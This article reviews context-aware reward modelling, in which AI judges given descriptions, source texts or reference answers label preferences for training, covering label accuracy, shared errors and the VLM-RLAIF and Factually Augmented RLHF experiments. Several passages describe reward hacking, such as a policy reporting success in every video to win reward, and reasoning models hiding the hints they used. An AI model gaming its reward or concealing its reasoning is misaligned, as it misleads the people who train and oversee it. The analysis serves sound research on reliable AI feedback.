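# Context-aware reward modelling: do AI judges label preferences better when given reference descriptions?

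## Preference labels, AI judges and the context they are given

Context-aware reward modelling is a way of making training data for AI models. An AI judge reads two responses to the same request, along with extra material relevant to the request, such as a written description of a video, and picks the better response. *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024) coined the name for a system that answers questions about videos. Judges in other tasks may also get extra material, such as the original article when judging summaries or a worked solution when judging mathematics. Whether this material makes the judge's choices more accurate, and by how much, is still disputed.

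### How a choice becomes a trained model

Developers want chatbots to be helpful and truthful, but nobody can write those qualities down as a formula. It is easier to have someone read two responses to the same request and say which is better. The record of that choice is a preference label. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used such labels to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 labelled pairs. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then trained the chatbot itself, called the policy, to write responses that earn high scores.

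Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this procedure but replaces the contractors with an AI judge. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave the judge a prompt containing instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries of it. They then read off the probabilities that the judge's next word would be "1" or "2", which can give a soft label, such as 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other. They estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, against $0.67 for a human one, which helps explain why the method spread. People liked the resulting policy's summaries as often as those of a policy trained on human labels.

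The step from labels to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to request $x$, the model sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give the first response a 62% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

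$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the judge preferred and $y_l$ the one it rejected. In the example the loss is 0.47 if the label favours the higher-scoring response and 0.97 if it favours the other. A label that contradicts the scores therefore pulls on them harder than one that confirms them, and nothing in the formula can tell whether the label was right. With a soft label, the loss counts both outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

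The policy $\pi$ then learns to maximise its expected score minus a penalty, $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, for moving away from its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which replaces $r(x,y)$ in the loss above with a quantity computed from the policy, $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Training on the labels then directly raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls DPO the foundation of modern preference alignment, so in much current work the policy is trained directly on the judge's labels, with no reward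 model in between to smooth out their errors.

### A labelling prompt, without and with a description

The following prompt condenses one that Ahn and colleagues print, together with their worked example. Without a description it would run roughly like this:

> Attached: frames from the video.
>
> Pick the better answer, or the less wrong one, and briefly explain your choice.
>
> Question: Can you describe the video in detail?
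>
> Answer 1: A man lifts 90 kg, struggles with 95 kg, fails at 100 kg and walks away frustrated.
>
> Answer 2: A man lifts 90 kg, then 95 kg, then 101 kg, and looks confident.

The version with a description inserts two lines before the question:

> Description of the video: A man lifts weights in a gym, going from 90 kg to 101 kg, and gets the weight over his head every time.
>
> Take both the video and this description into account.

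Adding the description changes the judge's task, while the judge, the frames, the question and the answers stay the same. Without the description, the judge must work out from the frames alone whether the last lift succeeded. Ahn and colleagues argue that current video models are poor at this because their visual component was built for still images and captures the order of events badly. With the description, the judge can decide by comparing the answers with that text. In the printed example it chose Answer 2, and its explanation repeats the description almost word for word. Whether the label is correct therefore depends largely on whether the man really lifted 101 kg.

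The description here is a narrative. The researchers cut the video into clips, had a model caption each clip, and joined the captions. The same model then acted as judge.

### Kinds of context and where it enters

In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write judging as $\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\mathrm{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$, where a language model produces a verdict, $\mathcal{E}$, from the material under evaluation, $x$, combined with a context, $C$. Their $C$ includes everything else in the prompt, including its template and any earlier dialogue. Context-aware reward modelling uses "context" more narrowly, to mean material other than the user's input and the responses being compared. Four kinds of context in this narrower sense are common.

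A description puts the content of an image or video into words. The judge often has the image or video already, but the description is easier to use. Source material is the text a response was supposed to be based on, such as an article or a set of retrieved passages. In one template that Gu and colleagues reproduce, the judge is given a news article followed by two summaries and has to choose the better summary. The model is an informed judge when it has the article and a blind judge when it doesn't. A blind judge can assess how a summary reads but has to guess whether it is faithful to the article.

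A reference answer is a response to the same request, supplied as an example of a good one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, listed grading with a reference as one of three basic ways to use a judge, and applied it to mathematics problems. A rubric supplies criteria and need not contain any facts about the case. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. Their measure of contradictory verdicts fell by 16.1%. They take this as a sign that judges otherwise shift their criteria from pair to pair.

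Context $c$ of any kind can enter the procedure at three points, and the choice has practical consequences.

- In the judge's prompt only. The label reflects $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, c)$, but the reward model learns a score $r(x,y)$ that does not depend on $c$. This is the arrangement of Ahn and colleagues, whose reward model sees the video, the question and the responses, and never the narrative. It has to learn to reach the judge's conclusions without the judge's notes.
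- In the reward model's input only. The labels come from a judge, or from people, without the extra material, and the reward model computes $r(x,y,c)$. Someone must then supply a description or reference answer for every request in the policy's training, since the reward model expects one each time it gives a score.
- In both. The reward model can then use the same evidence that produced the labels, at the cost of preparing context for both stages.

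DPO has no separate reward model, so the judge's prompt is the natural place for context. In a variant that Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the judge itself scores every response from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, so again there is no separate reward model to give context to.

### Measuring label accuracy

Label accuracy is the share of a judge's labels that match a trusted standard, nearly always human labels. For $D$ pairs, Lee and colleagues compute

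$$z_{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_j P^{\text{AI}}_{i,j} = p^{H}_i\big],$$

which turns each soft label into a plain choice and counts how often it agrees with the human choice $p^H_i$. Guessing scores 50%. Their best prompt reached 78.0% on summaries.

The order in which judges read the responses can change their verdicts. When the responses were swapped, the largest of the three judges in that study still picked the same position in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, though their test was deliberately hard because one model had written both answers. The usual remedy, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), is to try both orders. Lee and colleagues then average the probabilities, which nearly always leaves a winner, while Zheng and colleagues declare a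 response the winner only if it wins in both orders and otherwise record a tie.

Ties can also arise from the prompt's design. Some prompts force a choice between two responses, some allow a tie, and some separate "both good" from "both bad". Human labellers are sometimes indifferent too. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI study that produced the summary labels Lee and colleagues used, compared its labellers' choices with its researchers' but excluded comparisons where either was indifferent.

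These choices can decide the result of a test of context. For example, a judge might be right in both orders on 70 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 10, and contradict itself on 20. Its accuracy is 70% if contradictions count as errors, 80% if each earns half a point, and 87.5% if the researchers drop them. If a description then made the judge fully consistent but no better at identifying the preferred response, the 20 contradictory pairs would split evenly into 10 right and 10 wrong, and accuracy would be 80% under every rule. The same change would therefore count as a gain of 10 points under the first rule, no change under the second, and a loss of 7.5 points under the third.

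### Human labels as a standard

People often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had talked over. The higher agreement after discussion suggests that much of the disagreement comes from people missing things rather than from differences in taste.

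A rough calculation shows how disagreement between labellers limits a judge's score. If every pair has one truly better response and each labeller independently picks it with probability $q$, two labellers agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. An agreement rate of 72.6% then implies a $q$ of about 0.84, so a judge that never made a mistake would score 84% against a single labeller. A judge could score higher only by copying human errors. The 78.0% that Lee and colleagues report looks strong by comparison, especially beside the 73–77% agreement among humans that they cite. The comparison is slightly generous to the judge, however, because they tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident.

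Reported agreement rates also depend on how they are calculated. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time on their benchmarks, as often as people agreed with each other. Feng and colleagues cite human agreement of 63% for one of the same benchmarks, MT-Bench. The gap is most likely due to differences in how ties were treated. In their own 2025 study, Feng and colleagues had different people judge each pair in each order, and the verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the thirteen AI judges in that study, gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of hard pairs.

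A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans supply the ratings, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing who the labellers were. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two groups. The average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated with the rest of the group's at about 0.62, and the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The exact gap may not hold elsewhere, because the study used a single dataset and the experts could see one another's scores in a second round.

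Feng and colleagues point out that annotators miss small errors in long answers. This creates a further problem for tests of context, because if a description or source document lets the judge catch an error that the human labeller missed, the better label lowers the judge's measured accuracy.

### Accurate labels and better policies

Many studies train one policy on labels made with context and another on labels made without it, then compare the finished models without measuring label accuracy. This is a reasonable test of whether context is useful, but how a policy turns out depends on several things besides the accuracy of its labels.

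Lee and colleagues measured how one change to the judge's prompt affected the labels, the reward model and the policy, with mixed results. A more detailed prompt that also asked the judge to reason first raised label accuracy on summaries from 76.1% to 78.0%. The reward model trained on these better labels was less accurate on held-out human preferences, at 74.2% against 77.9%, but people preferred its policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. With only two policies to compare, Lee and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion.

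Theory gives one reason why this can happen. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs it ranks correctly, and set beside it the variance of its scores over the responses that the policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

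A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still give all the likely responses nearly the same score, which leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove, for an idealised form of training, that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average variance of these scores to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. A policy can therefore learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a very inaccurate one. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the role of variance.

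*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found something similar in practice. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on it produced policies of about the same quality, but a mismatch between the reward model's base model and the policy clearly reduced policy quality.

Whether a policy improves is therefore weak evidence of whether the labels behind it were more accurate. Ahn and colleagues compare finished models on video benchmarks, but they do not report how often the judge's choices, with or without the narrative, matched those of people who had watched the video.

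## What context can and cannot add: the argument from information

We need experiments to tell whether the narratives made Ahn and colleagues' labels more accurate, but we can work out part of the answer from what the judge is given. Context can supply facts the judge lacks, as source material mostly does, or put facts it already has into a form that is easier to use, as a description of a video mostly does when the judge can also see the video. The second kind of help is less dependable.

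### Facts the judge has not seen

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives a clear example of a judge lacking the facts it needs. Someone asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a home. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A judge shown only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When also shown the passages, the same judge flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot.

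The reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no prices. A blind judge sees the same words in both situations, so it has no basis for different verdicts. If the passages contain a price in 70% of the cases where the assistant writes such a reply, no judge that sees only the reply, however capable, can be right more than 70% of the time.

The general version of this limit is the data-processing inequality. Let $F$ be the fact that decides between two responses, $X$ the material the judge has, and $t(X)$ anything computed from that material. Then

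$$I(t(X);F) \le I(X;F),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Longer reasoning and repeated readings of the same text are both forms of $t$, so neither can add to what $X$ contains about $F$.

The judge's training may still give it relevant information. For example, it can detect without reading the article that a summary is wrong to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Kumar and colleagues treat this knowledge as a partial and unreliable second channel of information. They did not estimate any information-theoretic quantities, and most of the numerical predictions from their wider theory failed. The inequality establishes that a blind judge's performance has a limit, but that limit has to be measured.

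### A description of a video the judge can also see

If a description comes entirely from the video, it is itself a $t(X)$, and the inequality now implies that an ideal judge with the video would gain nothing from the description. The judge would lose nothing either, since it could ignore the description.

Real judges have limits, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that allows for them. They restrict the observer to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that it can actually apply, and define usable information as the resulting fall in its lowest achievable prediction loss:

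$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to F) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(F \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(F \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(F \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](F)\big].$$

Their example is an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it, so decryption increases the usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this is compatible with the data-processing inequality, because decryption makes existing information more usable without creating any. A caption might do the same for a judge that handles text better than video frames.

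Usable information in this sense can never be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the observer be able to ignore the extra input. A judge told to take the description into account may use it even when it should ignore it. Even in theory, the guarantee holds only on average. In a single case, according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a model can do better without an input than with it.

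How much a caption can recover depends on where the judge loses the information. In a vision-language model, an encoder turns the image into numbers, which pass through a connector to a language model. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector and found that 40–60% of them changed. High losses in parts of an image reliably predicted where models would struggle with questions. The encoder can lose information too. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that LLaVA-OneVision's fine-tuned encoder did worse than the original encoder on all six tests of visual information, and that the language model failed to make up the loss on three of them.

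When the same model writes the caption, it uses the same encoder and connector, so the caption will also lack whatever they discard. A captioner with a better encoder could supply the missing information, and so could one that receives more frames than the judge, which is one possible advantage of captioning a video clip by clip. The inequality limits what anyone can derive from the judge's own frames, but the full video may contain more.

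Experiments on answering questions, a simpler task than judging, mostly support this account. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, had four models describe images without seeing the question, then answer from their descriptions alone. Average accuracy was 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than with the image, so turning the image into text did not in itself improve accuracy. Kim, Min and Jung (2026), in *Read Before You Use*, tested the model Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about images stored during earlier tasks. It scored 53.9% with the images and 52.1% with its own captions added. It scored 75.6% when the dataset's reference captions replaced the images, though the test included only questions that those captions could answer.

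As a counterexample, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, found that older models gained 11 to 13 points on abstract visual puzzles when they first described each image. The instructions directed the models to objects, colours and shapes, which may have made them extract details they would otherwise have skipped. Even there, the choice of model to write the descriptions mattered more. On one set of puzzles, LLaVA-1.5 went from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions, and to 82.5% with descriptions by the stronger GPT-4o.

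### When a description raises label accuracy

A small calculation, with invented figures, shows what a description has to achieve. Suppose that a judge working alone picks the better response 60% of the time. A description covers the deciding fact, such as whether the last lift succeeded, with probability $c$. When it covers the fact, it is right about it with probability $a$, and the judge follows it. Otherwise the judge is on its own. Label accuracy is then

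$$c \cdot a + (1-c) \cdot 0.6.$$

| Coverage $c$ | Correctness $a$ | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 42% |

Subtracting the original 60% leaves a change of $c\,(a - 0.6)$, so the description helps only if $a$ is above 0.6, meaning that it is right about the deciding fact more often than the judge would have been without it. Coverage affects the size of the change but not its direction, so a more detailed description does more damage if its details are unreliable.

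The break-even point rises if descriptions mostly cover what is easy to see. Suppose the judge alone is right on 75% of the pairs that the description covers and 45% of the rest, which still averages 60% when $c = 0.5$. A description with $a = 0.7$ now lowers overall accuracy to 57.5%, even though 70% is higher than the judge's 60% average.

A judge that can spot bad descriptions has more room for error. If it follows correct descriptions with probability $f_1$ and wrong ones with probability $f_0$, and otherwise relies on its own judgement with accuracy $b$, the break-even condition becomes

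$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{f_0}{f_1} \cdot \frac{b}{1-b},$$

provided that the judge's own mistakes are independent of the description's. With $b = 0.6$, a judge half as likely to follow a wrong description as a correct one breaks even at $a = 0.43$.

The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some idea of realistic values. Captions from two models contained enough information to answer the question in 67.3% and 60.8% of cases. A caption that misstated the needed fact would presumably have failed this check, so these figures are closer to the product $c \cdot a$ than to $c$. They would imply a substantial gain if the model always used an adequate caption correctly. But Qwen3-VL-4B answered only 75.6% of questions correctly even when the captions contained everything it needed, so the simple formula overstates the benefit of descriptions.

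### When the description shares the responses' errors

Having one model write both the responses and the description can be convenient. However, the reward model learns about a fact from a pair of responses only if they disagree on it. Two responses from the same model disagree mostly on facts that model is unsure of, and its description is least reliable on those same facts.

A model's descriptions can be much less accurate on the facts its responses disagree about than they are overall. If a model gets a fact right with probability $s$ each time it writes a response or a description, two independent responses disagree about that fact with probability $2s(1-s)$. That is 9.5% for a fact with $s = 0.95$ and 49.5% for one with $s = 0.55$. With equal numbers of both kinds, the descriptions are right 75% of the time overall but only 61% of the time on pairs that disagree, because most of those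 pairs involve the harder facts. That is barely above break-even in the earlier example. When $s$ is below 0.5, the description favours the wrong response more often than not.

This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but models repeat particular mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models answer questions about medical images, then answer again without seeing their first attempt. When the first answer was wrong, the second repeated it or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own rather than another model's, after adjustment for each model's overall leniency. Medical images are a hard case, and the rate of accepting wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images.

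The risk is smaller when the judge can check a response against an independent text. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers based on retrieved passages and found that they detected errors about as well in their own model's answers as in other models' answers (F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 84.4 and 83.4). The researchers had induced these errors, so there was less reason to expect the judges to share them.

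Using a different model to write the description helps only to a limited extent, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, found similar overlap in 17 vision-language models. Question-by-question accuracy was correlated at 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. On one benchmark, the 17 models together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

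Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two causes of shared mistakes. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In one comparison, pairing models from different families reduced $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

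The same formula roughly estimates how often a description will support a false response. Suppose the model writing the responses and the model writing the description are each wrong 30% of the time. With $\rho = 0.36$, the description shares the error in 55% of the cases where the response is wrong. Using a description from another model family, with $\rho = 0.26$, reduces this to 48%. Staying within the family but halving the description's error rate reduces it to 35%. On these figures, a more accurate description helps more than one from a different family, although real correlations may be higher, since Gorbett and colleagues had models judge fixed claims rather than each other's writing.

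Similarity between models can also bias the judge directly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models checking solutions accepted more wrong ones from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If the judge, describer and policy are all built from one model, the same errors can therefore occur at all three stages.

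### From label accuracy to rewards

Under the Bradley-Terry model, label accuracy translates directly into a difference in scores. Suppose that labels favour the better of two responses with probability $p$, and let $\Delta$ be the score gap between them. The expected loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, or

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

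The fitted gap is zero at 50% accuracy, 0.41 at 60% and 0.85 at 70%, so it roughly doubles between 60% and 70%. At 40% the gap is −0.41, so the worse response gets the higher reward.

If every kind of pair has the same error rate, below 50%, mistakes shrink the reward gaps without reversing them. With 100 labels on similar pairs and a true accuracy of 60%, the observed share of correct labels will usually be within 10 points of 60%. With 10,000 labels it will usually be within one point, and the reward model can rank the responses correctly even though 40% of its labels are wrong. Developers can partly offset the smaller gaps by lowering the penalty $\beta$, since the policy depends on $\Delta/\beta$.

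Reward models tolerate random errors well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 80.4% after the researchers randomised a quarter of the training labels, 75.7% after half and 72.2% after three quarters. It fell close to chance, at 53.2%, only when all the labels were random. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that flipping labels did not affect accuracy up to a point. But random errors raise the number of labels needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward learning with noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The results followed the same scaling trend but fitted it less tightly, and the researchers suspect that the noise would need more samples to average out.

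More data can correct for random label errors but not for systematic ones. Two sets of labels can both be 70% accurate and still train different reward models. In the first, every kind of pair has a 30% error rate, and with enough data the reward model will learn to rank all of them correctly. In the second, the labels are always right except on questions about the order of events, which make up 30% of the pairs and are always labelled wrong. More data then only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking of those pairs. Overall label accuracy is the same in both cases, so a test of context should also report accuracy by type of question.

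Real errors lie between these extremes. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), they are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Even if most labels on those prompts are correct, the reward model will learn smaller reward gaps between responses to hard questions than to easy ones, and the policy will have less incentive to get the hard ones right.

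Adding judges does not remove an error that they share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a shared part $e_s$ and an individual part $e_i$. For $J$ judges, the variance of the average error is

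$$\mathrm{Var}(e_s) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e_i)}{J},$$

so only the individual part shrinks as the panel grows. If every judge reads the same faulty description, its mistakes belong to the shared part. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal such an error, because the same scores would result if the responses really were that much better or worse. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as labels from people who watched the video.

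Training can then exploit any remaining error, because the policy searches for high-scoring responses. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simple form of search that generates $K$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. In their analysis, errors that vary between responses can inflate the winner's score, and the upper limit on this inflation grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, so it doubles between 4 and 256 candidates. If descriptions of weightlifting videos regularly record failed lifts as successes, a policy trained on the resulting labels can raise its score by reporting success every time.

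## Training experiments that give the judge or reward model a description

Researchers first gave a reward model written descriptions to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher scores without doing its task any better. For example, a policy might report success in every weightlifting video because its reward model favours success. Two systems, from September 2023 and February 2024, set the pattern for later work. Both did better on most measures than versions trained without descriptions, but it is less clear that the descriptions caused the difference.

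### Captions for the reward model

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, used human feedback to train LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. They spent about $3,000 on 10,000 human comparisons. Crowdworkers saw an image, a conversation and two possible replies, and chose the reply with fewer hallucinations (claims the image does not support). If the replies tied, the crowdworkers chose the more helpful one.

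In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's responses. Sun and colleagues had built it from the same model as the policy, so it was also poor at relating text to images. Other developers had dealt with reward hacking by collecting new human labels as the policy changed, which is expensive. Sun's team instead gave the reward model text that people had already written. It received five captions for each photograph from COCO, a public image collection, and three short explanations of the correct answer for each question from another dataset. The team placed this text between the image and the user's question, both when training the reward model on human labels and when using it to score the policy's responses.

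People wrote the captions, which could therefore contain facts that the reward model's own encoder had missed. But each COCO caption is a single sentence about the main contents of a picture, and it leaves out most of the details a user might ask about.

Factually Augmented RLHF, as the team called the method, also changed the reward in two ways that had nothing to do with captions. On yes/no and multiple-choice questions with known answers, a correct response earned 2 points and an incorrect one earned none. In addition, a response of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) had its score changed by

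$$k \cdot \frac{n}{896},$$

where $k$ was −10 for general questions, −40 for requests for a detailed description, and +2.5 for questions needing complex reasoning. A 300-token description therefore lost 13.4 points, and cutting it to 150 tokens would win back half of them.

The team compared the method with ordinary RLHF on four benchmarks. MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-4 grades the responses using a human-written answer, and it agreed with people in 94% of cases in one check. POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test. The policy had 7 billion parameters throughout.

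| Training | Reward model size | MMHal-Bench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | – | 1.8 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 48.9 |
| Factually Augmented RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 51.4 |

With the larger reward model, the captions and the two other changes together raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.8 to 2.1 and lowered the POPE score from 82.7 to 81.5. They added 0.7 points on LLaVA-Bench, whereas moving from the smaller reward model to the larger one had added 5.6. The fall on POPE seems to reflect caution more than worse image recognition. The final model answered "yes" to 41.8% of POPE's questions, down from 47.1% before RLHF, while its average accuracy across the test's three versions fell only from 83.1% to 82.9%.

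The detailed MMHal-Bench results weaken the case that the method reduces hallucinations. The share of answers containing a hallucination was 67% before RLHF and 68% afterwards, a difference of about one question. For a 13-billion-parameter policy, it rose from 55% to 57%. The higher rating must therefore have come mainly from other qualities, such as how informative the answers were. Scores improved most on questions that involve comparing objects, from 1.42 to 2.42. Scores on questions about objects missing from the image fell from 2.08 to 1.83, although captions listing what is in the image ought to help with these questions. Sun and colleagues do not give a hallucination rate for ordinary RLHF, which might have done worse.

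### Narratives for the judge

Five months later, Ahn and colleagues gave the description to the judge instead of the reward model. Their system, VLM-RLAIF, needed no human comparisons. A video model that they had trained on example questions and answers wrote two answers to each question. It then wrote a narrative of the video from clips of up to 20 frames, and chose between its two answers given both the narrative and the video. This produced 40,000 preference labels.

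The team trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on these labels. Its prompt listed four qualities to look for (accuracy, helpfulness, natural language and conciseness) but left out the narrative. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the reward model on 100,000 examples.

To find out what the narrative contributed, they repeated the process with no description and with a description based on a single clip. Their benchmark rates a policy's answers from 0 to 5 on five qualities.

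| Training | Correctness | Detail | Grasp of context | Order of events | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLAIF | 2.79 | 2.82 | 3.37 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| RLAIF, no description | 3.26 | 3.11 | 3.74 | 2.78 | 3.14 |
| RLAIF, one clip | 3.44 | 3.20 | 3.89 | 2.97 | 3.36 |
| RLAIF, three clips | 3.63 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 3.23 | 3.32 |

RLAIF without any description produced most of the improvement, adding an average of 0.46 points across the five measures. The three-clip narrative added another 0.28. Going from one clip to three improved every score except consistency, which fell from 3.36 to 3.32.

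The narrative helped most with the order of events, where it contributed 0.45 of a total gain of 0.95. This fits Ahn and colleagues' view that video models handle time badly. The number of frames may also matter. One clip contains at most 20 frames and three contain at most 60, while the model normally samples 50 frames from a video. If the 20-frame limit also applied in the one-clip test, that description was based on fewer frames than the judge could sample. Its benefit would then have come from putting the content in words, and some of the further gain from three clips could be due to better coverage of the video.

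### How the narrative settled the weightlifting case

Ahn and colleagues' weightlifting example gives some idea of how the judge used a narrative. The narrative describes the man succeeding every time, but omits the 95 kg lift and how hard the lifts looked.

The judge rejected Answer 1, in which the lifter struggles with 95 kg before completing the lift and then fails at 100 kg, because it said the video did not show him struggling. The narrative does not establish this, since a man can struggle and still complete a lift. The judge appears to have assumed that anything the narrative left out did not happen. Its explanation also praises the video for stressing the importance of pushing oneself to improve. That statement is not in the narrative and comes almost word for word from Answer 2, one of the two answers the judge was supposed to be checking.

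The judge could have written its explanation without seeing the video. It may still have used the frames, because a model's stated reasons can be incomplete. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that reasoning models often fail to disclose the hints they relied on. But the same model wrote both answers and the narrative, so the narrative was in effect a third attempt at the same question, and the judge chose the answer that matched it. Ahn and colleagues mark that answer as correct.

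### Other explanations for the gains

Neither experiment measured label accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the captions could not have affected it, because people supplied the labels and only the reward model received the captions. The ablation does not include how often the reward model agreed with people on new comparisons with and without captions, which would be the relevant measure.

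The closest test is a preliminary experiment in which Sun and colleagues used their reward model to filter LLaVA's training data. They discarded 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples and trained new models on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores were 81.8, 81.5 and 81.2 respectively, against 81.0 for the original model, and scores on the other three benchmarks hardly changed. If the reward model could reliably recognise hallucinated examples, removing them should have helped more. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's limitations may explain the small gains, but they also point out that a filtered dataset contains no bad answers for a model to learn to avoid.

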